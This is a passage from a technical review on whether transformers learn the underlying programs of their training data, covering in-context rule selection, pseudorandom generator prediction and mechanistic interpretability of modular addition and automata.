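Dalal and colleagues added a choice between two kinds of rule. Each sequence is equally likely to use a rotation, x → x + c mod 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15.

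Suppose the first three pairs are 2 → 7, 9 → 14 and 12 → 1, which all fit c = 5. If the rule is a rotation, the first pair has a probability of 1/16 and determines c, which makes the other two certain. If it is an arbitrary mapping, the three pairs have a probability of 1/16 × 1/15 × 1/14. The ratio between these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is

(1/16) / (1/16 × 1/15 × 1/14) = 15 × 14 = 210.

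Since the two classes were equally likely at the start, the probability of a rotation is now 210/211, or about 0.995. For the input 4, the ideal predictor gives 9 a probability of about 0.996 and divides the rest among the other 12 unused outputs. The entropy of this prediction is 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits if the mapping were known to be arbitrary. If the next pair is 4 → 10, the probability of a rotation falls to zero.

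The ideal predictor's preference for the simpler rule here comes from the training data, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments on random programs. The 16 rotations share half the probability in the training mixture, so each starts with a probability of at least 1 in 32, while any other mapping starts with about 1 in 42 trillion.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the ideal entropy on average, and one with 152 million came within 0.005. When a pair contradicted the rotation, the smaller network's uncertainty rose in a single step, as it should. In one training run, the network spent 80,000 steps only ruling out outputs that had already been used, then suddenly began recognising rotations. Similar delays have been seen in training on modular arithmetic.

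The network received no description of rotations, so it had to learn the class from outputs alone. But it may not be doing arithmetic. All 16 rotations appear in training, each roughly 300,000 times, and tables for all of them take only 1,024 bits. The network could store these tables and select the one that fits the prompt, instead of subtracting to find c and then adding it.

### Symbols that change meaning

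An ideal Bayesian predictor would do equally well whatever the symbols were called. Dalal and colleagues tested for this by relabelling the symbols at random in every sequence. For rotations and multiplication, the prompt began with a header giving the order of the symbols. The next table shows the average error in bits.

| Rules to distinguish | Ordinary numbers | New labels in every sequence |
|---|---:|---:|
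| Rotation or any mapping | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication modulo 17 or any mapping | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involution or any mapping | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involution or three-symbol cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |

On relabelled rotations, a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps didn't help. The formulas for the posterior give an average error of about 1.28 bits for a predictor that rules out used outputs but never considers rotations, which suggests the networks were doing something similar. Removing the header or replacing it with a wrong one made no difference, so the networks were also ignoring it.

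When the experimenters relabelled the numbers once and kept those labels throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. The network can therefore manage without the numbers' usual names, but in this set-up each symbol must keep its meaning. Dalal and colleagues conclude that fixed labels let gradient descent find modular arithmetic. The 16 stored tables would explain the result just as well, because they also work under any fixed labels and fail when the labels change.

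The success with multiplication is another example of fixed relabelling. The powers of 3 modulo 17 run 1, 3, 9, 10, 13 and so on through all the numbers from 1 to 16. Multiplying by 3 moves one place along this list, and multiplying by 9 moves two places, so each multiplication rotates the list.

Unlike rotations, involutions don't depend on any order of the symbols. In this task, an involution swaps the symbols in pairs, so if a → b then b → a. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) states that, in general, a relabelling leaves a task unchanged only if it preserves the relations the task depends on. Every relabelling of an involution gives another involution, but only 128 of the roughly 21 trillion ways to relabel 16 symbols turn every rotation into a rotation.

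Tables for all 2,027,025 involutions on 16 symbols would take about 130 million bits. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, the network could hold about 10 million bits, so it must have learned something more general than a set of tables. Dalal and colleagues suggest that an attention head could find the earlier pair whose output matches the current input and copy that pair's input, but they did not check for such a head. Their prompts also followed a regular schedule of two new inputs and then an earlier output, so the network might have relied partly on position.

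The network also distinguished involutions from mappings made of three-symbol cycles. No mapping belongs to both classes, so the network can't have succeeded by defaulting to the narrower class until an example contradicted it.

### Whether relabelling is a general obstacle

Dalal and colleagues split the task into parts to find out why networks fail on relabelled rotations. One network received the header and a symbol and had to output the corresponding number, and it reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 training steps. Another received the header and the symbol for x and had to output the symbol for x + c. Its accuracy was only 18.6% after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for chance.

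Dalal and colleagues conclude that networks can read the header but don't learn to pass the result on to addition. However, the test doesn't isolate addition, because the second network also had to turn the sum back into a symbol, and no separate test covered that step.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of combination theoretically in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their task alternates between k mappings given in the prompt and k fixed mappings that the network has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution. But a statistical-query learner, the usual stand-in for gradient descent, needs resources that grow exponentially with k if it trains only on the full task. When the training data includes easier cases, gradient descent can learn the task with resources that grow only polynomially.

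A relabelled rotation needs only a few steps, so the exponential bound doesn't explain the failure. The remedy that Dalal and colleagues propose may still apply. They suggest adding a loss for decoding the symbols to the ordinary training of one network. They trained separate networks on decoding and on the combined task, and have not tested the added loss.

Another possible remedy is a chain of thought in which the network writes down the number for x, then the sum, then the symbol for the sum. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses similar training, in which retrieving a variable from the prompt and applying one group operation produce separate output tokens. The loss scores each token, and different weights learn each operation. The same approach would probably help with relabelled rotations, because the decoding step is easy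 to learn on its own. As with parity, though, the training data would then reveal the intermediate steps.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) provides better evidence. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to answer without written steps, using sequences of equations such as ab = c. The equations came from groups, which are sets with an operation that obeys certain laws, such as addition modulo 8. The symbols changed meaning in every sequence, and no header explained them. With enough equations in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect, even on questions whose answers the network could not copy from an earlier equation and on eight-element groups left out of training.

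The network mostly succeeded by using relations between symbols. It could copy the answer to ab from an earlier equation for ba, or recognise the identity element, which acts like 0 in addition. It also used elimination. For example, if ab = g and ad = h, then ae can be neither g nor h. Todd and colleagues confirmed several of these methods by changing the network's internal activity. The network was much weaker on questions that required chaining equations together through the associative law, which it answered with about 60% accuracy.

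A transformer can still answer questions about modular addition when the labels change, if the prompt contains enough of the addition table. Dalal and colleagues' prompts gave at most 15 pairs from a single rotation, and the network had to use the header to connect them to knowledge in its weights. Their networks didn't learn to do this, and neither did larger networks trained in the same way. It is still unknown whether different training would work.

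### Rules with two unknown constants

A further failure occurred with ordinary numbers and fixed meanings. Dalal and colleagues asked networks to distinguish affine maps, x → ax + b mod 17, from arbitrary mappings. The average error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. Polynomials of degree two to five gave similar results. Dalal and colleagues call this the polynomial barrier and attribute it to the depth of the arithmetic. To find a from two pairs, a network has to divide:

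a = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) mod 17.

One pair is enough to identify a rotation or a multiplication, but to identify an affine map the network must combine two pairs, and only a third can provide real evidence that the map is affine. Division alone can't explain the difficulty with affine maps, because finding the constant in x → cx also requires it, and the networks handled that class well. The weights also have enough room, since tables for all 272 affine maps would take about 19,000 bits.

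The training may also have been too short. The affine networks trained for 150,000 steps, and the rotation network had needed more than half that many to begin recognising rotations. Starting with a higher share of rotations made it learn about five times faster, but Dalal and colleagues did not try this or longer training on affine maps, and they leave open whether such changes would remove the barrier.

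Transformers can handle some affine rules, since Tao and colleagues' networks learned to predict linear congruential generators, which are also affine maps. But those networks were given consecutive outputs and relied on repeating binary digits, which a prime modulus such as 17 doesn't produce. The form of the examples and the choice of modulus may therefore matter a great deal.

### Language models on the involution task

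Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task, as text, to five general-purpose language models, all of which newer models have since replaced. With more pairs in the prompt, the models' predictions became more certain and moved towards the right class, but their errors were still large. GPT-4o's entropy was off by 0.60 bits on average, compared with 0.011 bits for the small network trained on this task.

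This comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the prompt stated only that the function was one-to-one, not that half the functions were involutions. A perfect Bayesian predictor with a different prior would also have shown an error. The measurements were also rough, because they relied on either the five most probable tokens or 20 sampled answers.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Three of the models answered correctly 6% to 9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the unused outputs. GPT-4o's direct predictions were right 21.4% of the time, and where the evidence for swapped pairs was strong, it gave the correct answer a probability of 98.7%. When it reasoned in writing, it noted that the function was one-to-one, missed the swaps and guessed. The test used a single prompt template and small samples. It also did not include relabelled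 rotations, so it doesn't show whether training on written steps would fix the failure on them.

### The limits of choosing from trained classes

To choose between rotations and arbitrary mappings, the network has to compare inputs with outputs across several pairs and weight the result correctly. Counting symbols can't distinguish the two classes, because every output is equally common under both.

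Transformers can also choose between different kinds of problem. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), a transformer trained on both linear regression and linear classification did well on both. Transformers trained on only one did worse on the other.

But in these experiments, the training data included every class of function tested. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested a transformer outside its training classes. They trained it on straight lines and sine waves, and it predicted new examples of each well. When they gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. The new rule just adds two familiar ones, so a learner with a general preference for short programs should have treated it as a likely candidate. Yadlowsky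 and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the space of functions than on any general ability of the network.

Transformers can sometimes generalize beyond the range of their training examples. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a limited range of linear functions could handle all linear functions once the training tasks were diverse enough. The excluded groups in Todd and colleagues' experiment are a similar case. In both, the new rules obeyed the same general laws as the rules seen in training.

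None of these experiments shows a network forming a new class of rule because the familiar ones don't fit, which is what Misra's example of Einstein requires. The rotation network did acquire a new class, but it did so by changing its weights over millions of sequences, half of them rotations. A network given a new kind of rule in a single prompt has only the examples in that prompt to learn from.

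## Predicting pseudorandom number generators

Transformers learn to predict some affine rules, including linear congruential generators. These generators are a good test of program recovery because their outputs look random even though a few lines of code produce them.

How random a pseudorandom generator's output looks depends on the size of its state. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, note that a linear congruential generator (LCG) needs 88 bits of state to pass BigCrush, a demanding suite of statistical tests. Permuted congruential generators (PCGs), which scramble an LCG's output, need 49 bits or fewer. Even a larger PCG may not pass every time. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) reports a BigCrush success rate of 69.8% for a basic 64-bit PCG. The transformer experiments use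 at most 32 bits for LCGs and 22 for PCGs. A 22-bit generator repeats after about 4 million outputs, so it has regularities that would be much harder to detect in a larger one.

### Solving for the constants

If a generator has the form x → ax + c mod 16, the consecutive outputs 1, 8, 11 determine a and c. They give a + c = 8 and 8a + c = 11, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives 7a = 3. Since 7 × 7 = 49 ≡ 1 mod 16, multiplying both sides by 7 gives a = 21 ≡ 5. Then c = 3, so the generator is x → 5x + 3 mod 16.

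The division works whenever the difference between the first two outputs, (a − 1)x + c, shares no factor with m. In a full-cycle generator, every prime factor of m divides a − 1 and none divides c, so the condition always holds. Three outputs are therefore enough for these generators if the modulus is known, even at m = 2³².

If the modulus is unknown, the differences between outputs reveal it. For 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 they are 7, 3, −1 and −5. Each difference is a times the one before it, modulo m, so the first times the third equals the square of the second, modulo m. Here

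7 × (−1) − 3² = −16 and 3 × (−5) − (−1)² = −16.

Both results must be multiples of m, and their greatest common divisor is 16. *Improving Classical Authentication with Quantum Communication* (2008) notes that five such results, computed from eight outputs, are enough in practice.

### Unseen multipliers and unseen moduli

For the modulus m = 2³², Tao and colleagues trained on about a million sequences from 1,024 multipliers and 1,024 increments, and tested on 512 other multipliers and 64 other increments. When they withheld whole moduli, they trained the largest network on 32,768 other moduli between 1,024 and 65,536, about half the integers in that range.

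A withheld modulus therefore usually had close neighbours in training, but these may have helped little, because an LCG's regularities depend on the factors of its modulus. For example, 2,048 is 2¹¹, while 2,047 is 23 × 89. This weakens the objection that the network was only interpolating between moduli it had seen in training.

Unseen increments are a weaker test. *The Wrap–Up on PCG Generators*, a critical review of the PCG family, points out that changing the increment often only shifts the whole sequence by a constant. For example, x → 5x + 3 mod 16 starting from 1 gives 1, 8, 11, 10, while x → 5x + 7 mod 16 starting from 0 gives 0, 7, 10, 9, with each term 1 lower.

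Unseen multipliers are harder, but the eight-places-back rule handles them without finding a, and so does a formula that needs only three outputs. In a full-cycle generator modulo 16, a − 1 is a multiple of 4, so (a − 1)² is zero modulo 16. It follows that

next = 3 × (last) − 3 × (second-last) + (third-last) mod 16.

After 1, 8, 11, this formula correctly gives 33 − 24 + 1 = 10, and it works for all 32 full-cycle generators. At m = 2³², a similar fixed formula needs the last 17 outputs. High accuracy on full-cycle generators with unseen multipliers therefore rules out memorised sequences, but a network could achieve it with a fixed formula, without working out a and c.

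In the smaller experiments, some training sequences repeated within the prompt, and the networks first learned the easier shortcut of copying them. Much later, they learned to predict sequences whose cycles were too long to repeat within the prompt, and their accuracy on the test generators rose at the same time. Networks trained only on short cycles never generalised to the test generators, while networks trained only on long cycles generalised without the delay.

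One layer with one attention head was enough when the modulus was fixed at 2,048. With unseen moduli, networks needed at least three layers, and performance dropped sharply with fewer. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether shallower networks can't represent a solution or training can't find one. Li and Zeng (2026), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that one layer with one head can run an LCG whose constants are built into the weights. So the extra layers are probably needed to work out which generator produced the prompt rather than to run it.

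Success also varied between training runs. At m = 2³², only one of five reached 100% accuracy and stayed there.

### The procedure inside the LCG networks

The networks rely on digits that repeat. In binary, the lowest digit of a full-cycle generator repeats every two steps, the next every four, and so on. For example, the mod-16 sequence 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 becomes 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2 modulo 4, which keeps only the lowest two digits. A predictor that looks back four places can copy those two digits. The remaining digits also follow a simpler pattern at that distance, since taking every fourth number of the mod-16 sequence, starting from 1, gives 1, 5, 9, 13.

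Some other moduli require digits in bases besides 2. When m = 7,776 = 2⁵ × 3⁵, the repeating digits are the base-2 digits of each number's remainder modulo 2⁵ and the base-3 digits of its remainder modulo 3⁵. Together, these digits identify every number below m.

Tao and colleagues found binary digits in the vectors that a network learned for the numbers. In the network trained on modulus 2,048, the vectors varied most along a direction that separated even numbers from odd ones. The next two directions grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 4. The network had received each number as a single token, so it was never given the binary digits.

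The attention pattern fits the same account. At each position, the network attended most to the number 2ᵏ places back, for the largest k that the prompt allowed, and next most to the number half as far back. Its accuracy rose in steps when the prompt reached 2, 4, 8, 16 numbers and so on, as each longer distance let it copy another digit. When Tao and colleagues restricted the network's attention to these two numbers, it copied the low digits more reliably than with only one, but it still needed its weaker attention to other positions to predict the high digits.

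A network trained on many moduli has to choose the right digits for each prompt. Heads in its first layer grouped numbers by their remainders modulo different primes or products of those primes. For m = 2,352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7², Tao and colleagues replaced the output of the head that grouped numbers modulo 14 with a constant. The network could no longer predict the base-7 digits, but it still predicted the base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance. A head in a later layer attended to positions that were multiples of 4 steps back for m = 2,048 and multiples of 14 steps back for m = 2,352.

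The head that estimates the modulus is less exact. In one case where the true modulus was 2,048, its output best matched 2,033. Tao and colleagues suggest that the repeating digits correct the error. If the lowest five binary digits repeat, the modulus should be a multiple of 32, and the multiple nearest to 2,033 is 2,048. They call this argument hypothetical and leave open how this network computes the higher digits.

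This is good evidence of partial mechanistic recovery, since the procedure depends on the generator's arithmetic. But the experiments don't show a step that solves for a and c, and the choice of tokens helped the networks in the larger experiments, where Tao and colleagues split each number into digits in base 256 or base 243. Base 256 worked better when the modulus was a power of 2, and base 243 worked better when it was a power of 3.

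### Predicting scrambled outputs

A PCG keeps the LCG's state hidden and outputs a scrambled part of it. In the main version that Tao and Barkeshli studied, the generator combines the two halves of the state, writing 1 where their binary digits differ and 0 where they agree. It then rotates the result by an amount set by the state's first few digits.

The 8-bit state 10110110 has halves 1011 and 0110, and their XOR is 1101. If the state's first two bits (10, or 2 in decimal) set the rotation, 1101 rotates two places to the right and the output is 0111. Sixteen states produce this output, so the last output alone doesn't determine the next one. The rotation also mixes bits that repeat quickly with bits that repeat slowly.

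Tao and Barkeshli trained four-layer transformers on several scrambling methods with 16-bit states and 8-bit outputs, again testing on unseen multipliers and increments. Networks trained on one method were close to 100% accurate after 128 outputs. A single network trained on all the methods exceeded 90% accuracy on each after 512 outputs. It received no labels identifying the methods, but by the 128th output its internal activity clearly differed between methods.

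They also tested truncated LCGs, which output only the highest bits of the state. When the state had 16 bits and only the top one was visible, a transformer predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time. Full-cycle generators of this size have 2⁴⁵ combinations of multiplier, increment and starting state, so identifying one takes at least 45 bits, and the network had seen 255. Guessing would be right half the time, so the network evidently used much of that information.

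Larger states made training much harder. At m = 2²⁰, a network starting from random weights was only 4% accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli raised this to 97% with a curriculum. They started the network from weights trained on m = 2¹⁸ and kept some sequences from that generator in the training data, beginning at 1% of the data and falling to zero. Longer training might also have worked without the curriculum. Still, as with the intermediate steps for parity, the easier generators gave the network help that the large generator's outputs alone don't contain.

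The network's representation of the outputs seems to be part of what transfers. It placed 00001111, 00011110 and 11110000, which are rotations of one another, in the same cluster. The first two directions of variation tracked the number of 0s and the number of separate runs of 0s, neither of which changes under rotation. The same structure appeared at larger moduli.

These clusters suggest that the network learned something about the rotation in the generator's code, but they don't show that it undoes the rotation to find the hidden state. Some clusters mix outputs that aren't rotations of each other, such as 00010111 and 00110011, and the first four directions account for only about 15% of the variation. Tao and Barkeshli say that a full explanation of the mechanism is still missing.

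### Why the context length matters

For LCGs with a fixed modulus m, the number of outputs a transformer needed to reach 100% accuracy grew roughly as m^(1/4). At that rate, it would need about 16 times as many outputs for m = 2³² as for m = 2¹⁶, while the algebraic method needs three for either.

For PCGs, reaching 90% accuracy took about ½√m outputs, which is 128 at m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 at m = 2²². The exponent of m depends on the definition of success, and it fell from 1/2 to about 1/3 when Tao and Barkeshli required only a fixed multiple of chance accuracy.

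Tao and Barkeshli calculate that about five outputs are enough to identify the multiplier, increment and starting state at any of these sizes, so a lack of information doesn't explain this growth. The networks' reliance on repeating digits is a more likely cause. At m = 2¹⁶, 128 places is the distance at which the lowest seven digits of the hidden state repeat. PCG accuracy also rises in steps at powers of two, although Tao and Barkeshli haven't established which patterns the networks use.

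A published attack on PCGs uses the low digits more efficiently. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, attacked PCG64, which has a 128-bit state, a 64-bit output and a fixed, public multiplier. If the increment is known, the attack runs as follows:

1. Guess the lowest 20 bits of the first state and the rotations used for three outputs, 38 bits in all. The low bits form a smaller LCG of their own, so the guess also gives the low bits of every later state.
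2. Undo the rotations and use the known low bits to recover some bits from the other half of each state. This leaves a truncated LCG.
3. Find the full state from these partial values. The possible sequences form a regular grid of points called a lattice, and the right one is the grid point nearest to the known digits.
4. Check the result against another output, and try a new guess if it fails.

Recovering the seed takes three outputs and about 20 minutes of processor time when the increment is known. When the increment is secret, a longer version of the attack needs 64 outputs and just under 20,000 processor hours. Bouillaguet and colleagues tested both attacks on sequences supplied by Melissa O'Neill, who designed the PCG family, and returned the correct seeds the next day.

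| Method | Generator | Known or fixed beforehand | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Algebra | Full-cycle LCG of any size | Modulus | 3 |
| Algebra | LCG of any size | Only that it is an LCG | about 8 |
| Transformer | LCG up to 2³² | Modulus | grows as m^(1/4) |
| Bouillaguet and colleagues | PCG64, 2¹²⁸ | All but the starting state | 3 |
| Bouillaguet and colleagues | PCG64, 2¹²⁸ | All but the state and increment | 64 |
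| Transformer | PCG up to 2²² | Modulus and scrambling method | about ½√m |

Tao and Barkeshli describe their tasks as beyond published attacks because the attack on PCG64 assumes a known multiplier. That seems fair for the scrambled generators but less so for simpler ones, since Bouillaguet and colleagues cite earlier methods for plain and truncated LCGs with unknown multipliers and moduli. The networks also had the advantage of training on a million or more sequences from the same family before seeing the test sequence.

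The attack may test billions of guesses for one sequence, while a four-layer network makes each prediction in a single pass. The network may need to see more outputs than the attack partly because it can do so little computation on each one. By Tao and Barkeshli's formulas, a trained network needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations to predict a sequence at m = 2²², while trying every multiplier, increment and state takes about 10¹⁷. But training the network takes about 10¹⁹, so brute force takes less computation overall unless there are roughly a hundred sequences to predict.

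### Generators in real use

PCG64 is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used scientific library for Python. Its state has 2¹²⁸ possible values, 2¹⁰⁶ times as many as the largest PCG that Tao and Barkeshli tested. If ½√m held at that size, a transformer would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about 9 billion billion. With an exponent of one third instead of one half, it would still need trillions. Both figures extrapolate very far from a trend measured on five small sizes, and a network trained only on PCG64's fixed multiplier would have an easier task. Still, a network using the procedure seen in these experiments wouldn't be a practical way to predict PCG64.

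Older methods already predict many everyday generators. *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle* (2026) describes software that uses lattices to recover the state of Java's standard generator from observations in the game Minecraft. An observer can recover the state of the Mersenne Twister, which Python's random module uses, from 624 consecutive outputs, according to *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023). Li and Zeng trained transformers to reproduce shortened outputs of the Mersenne Twister, but the near-perfect accuracy they report is on the training data, which a large enough network could have memorised. No efficient learner should be able to predict cryptographically secure generators.

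## What the trained weights compute

The networks that predict linear congruential generators copy repeating digits, but part of their computation is still unexplained. In networks that do modular addition, by contrast, researchers have traced almost every step from the input to the answer.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon solved every training problem but did badly on the remaining pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

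The trained network arranges the numbers around a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. With a modulus of 16, neighbouring numbers would be 22.5 degrees apart, which puts 14 at 315 degrees and 6 at 135 degrees. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 14 + 6, the cosines are 0.707 and −0.707 and the sines are −0.707 and 0.707, so the identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. This is the point at 90 degrees, which belongs to 4, and 20 mod 16 is 4.

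The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The answer 4 gets 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 get 0.92, and 12, on the opposite side, gets −1. With a modulus of 113, the neighbours would get 0.998, barely less than the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding one to a number moves it 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of the way around. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

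A circular arrangement answers Chollet's objection about smoothness only if training can find it. Here, gradient descent found it from the examples alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that learned modular addition from pictures.

Regular patterns in the weights could be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the feed-forward layer that carry the cosines and sines of the sum. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing. This is strong evidence of mechanistic recovery, because one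 calculation produces all 12,769 answers. The recovered program is specific to addition modulo 113, because the spacing on every circle depends on that modulus.

The interventions also showed when the procedure developed. The network memorised its training problems in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, but its accuracy on new problems stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. Barak and colleagues also found steady progress during a flat stretch of the test curve in their parity experiments.

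The network had about 226,000 weights, which could have stored all 12,769 answers even at the low capacity that Song and Ye measured, so lack of space didn't force it to generalise. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay favoured the circles because they solve the task with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, so training did select a general procedure here, contrary to the fourth premise of Misra's argument. But the selection depended on weight decay, which isn't part of the prediction loss.

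### Clocks and pizzas

Equally accurate networks can use different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer added angles in the way just described, which they call the clock. A version with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles.

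If the numbers 0 to 15 are evenly spaced around a circle, the pairs 1 and 3, 5 and 15, and 8 and 12 all sum to 4 modulo 16, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The lines cut the circle into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the pizza.

The numbers 14 and 6 also sum to 4, but they are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet, so it gives no information about the sum. The two procedures' scores for a candidate c reflect this difference:

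clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle of one step. The extra factor makes the pizza less decisive as a and b approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three it was 91.4%, because a pair on opposite sides of one circle is usually closer together on another. On a single isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

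Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could switch it from one procedure to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel, and others didn't use circles.

Whether all these networks recovered the program behind their data depends on how abstractly that program is described. The clock and the pizza use different operations, since the clock has to multiply its inputs and the pizza needs only absolute values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several pieces of partial information. Either procedure seems reasonable to accept as mechanistic recovery, provided that the same calculation gives the right answer on every valid input. The pizza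 can meet this condition by combining enough circles, but not with a single circle.

A simple procedure can also look complicated. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysts' choice of a mathematical basis suited to addition. The pattern is much clearer when the numbers are ordered as successive powers of one number, as in the earlier example modulo 17. The network multiplies by adding the exponents on a circle. Failing to find a short procedure in a network's weights is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

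### Many steps in a few layers

The program for modular addition takes one step, but many programs repeat a step for every item in the input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines with a finite number of states. At each step, the machine computes its new state from its old state and the next input:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

A transformer can use far fewer layers than there are steps if it combines the steps before applying them to a state. Suppose the inputs are eight shuffles of five objects. One layer can merge the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, leaving four combined shuffles. The next layer reduces these to two, and a third reduces them to one. At this rate 1,000 shuffles take about ten layers, compared with 1,000 if each layer handled one shuffle. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate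 any finite-state machine with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length and a width that depends only on the number of states.

Some machines need even fewer layers. Parity needs one, because attention can count the 1s at once and the feed-forward network can then check whether the count is odd. Two layers can track a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor is. A fixed number of layers probably can't track shuffles of five objects, for the reason given earlier about circuits of fixed depth.

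Liu and colleagues call all of these solutions shortcuts, but in a different sense from the one used so far, because theirs are exact for every input of a given length. In their experiments, shallow transformers learned accurate solutions for a wide variety of machines, though these often failed at lengths not used in training. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) found more mixed results with machines that compute numerical states. On sequences of 64 inputs, training reached the target error for more than half of the machines, and the number of layers required didn't always match the six that the theory suggests.

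A six-layer network that follows 64 steps can't be doing one step per layer, so it would be a mistake to look for the original loop in its weights. Merging steps in pairs is equivalent to the original program at the trained length, but unlike that program, it can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires.

### A loop learned one length at a time

Each step of the Collatz sequence halves an even number, or triples an odd number, adds one and halves the result. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers to predict a later odd number in the sequence from an earlier one. The program for this has two loops. The first repeats n → (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. Starting from 7, the first loop runs three times, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving 13.

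Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers, each on about 300 million examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. The transformers differed only in the base used to write the numbers. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

These percentages correspond to particular loop lengths. If the first loop runs k times and the second runs k′ times, the answer is

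((3/2)ᵏ (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′,

and a random odd number has these loop lengths with probability 1/2^(k+k′). Both loops run once for a quarter of the inputs. The first runs twice and the second once for another eighth. A network that handles only the first group is right 25% of the time, and one that handles both is right 37.5% of the time, which matches bases 3 and 11. Networks in every base learned the groups in the same order. Given enough detail about the loop lengths, accuracy within a group was either above 95% or below 1%.

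The errors were just as regular. In over 90% of failures, the arithmetic was right but the number of repetitions was wrong. For example, starting from 13, the first loop gives 20, and the second gives 10 and then 5. A network that has learned to halve only once in this case answers 10.

The base matters because the last binary digits of n determine the loop lengths. The first loop, for example, runs once for each consecutive 1 at the end of n in binary. These digits are easy to read in base 32, where each digit stands for five binary digits, but in an odd base they depend on every digit of the number. Even so, networks using odd bases grouped their inputs by binary ending. When Charton and Narayanan trained separate networks to convert between bases, nearly all failed unless one base was a multiple of the other.

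Charton and Narayanan consider this a full account of the learned algorithm, but they inferred it from the outputs, so it doesn't establish how the weights carry out the calculation. If they are right, the networks learned the general formula and a short list of loop lengths, but not the rule for when a loop should stop. High accuracy can hide this. In base 32, the network was wrong on every input that needed more than nine rounds of the first loop, but only about one input in 500 needs that many, so the network could still reach 99.7% accuracy.

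### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of a much larger task, and their methods are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 paper by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, describes a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Together these neurons explained most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models were using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

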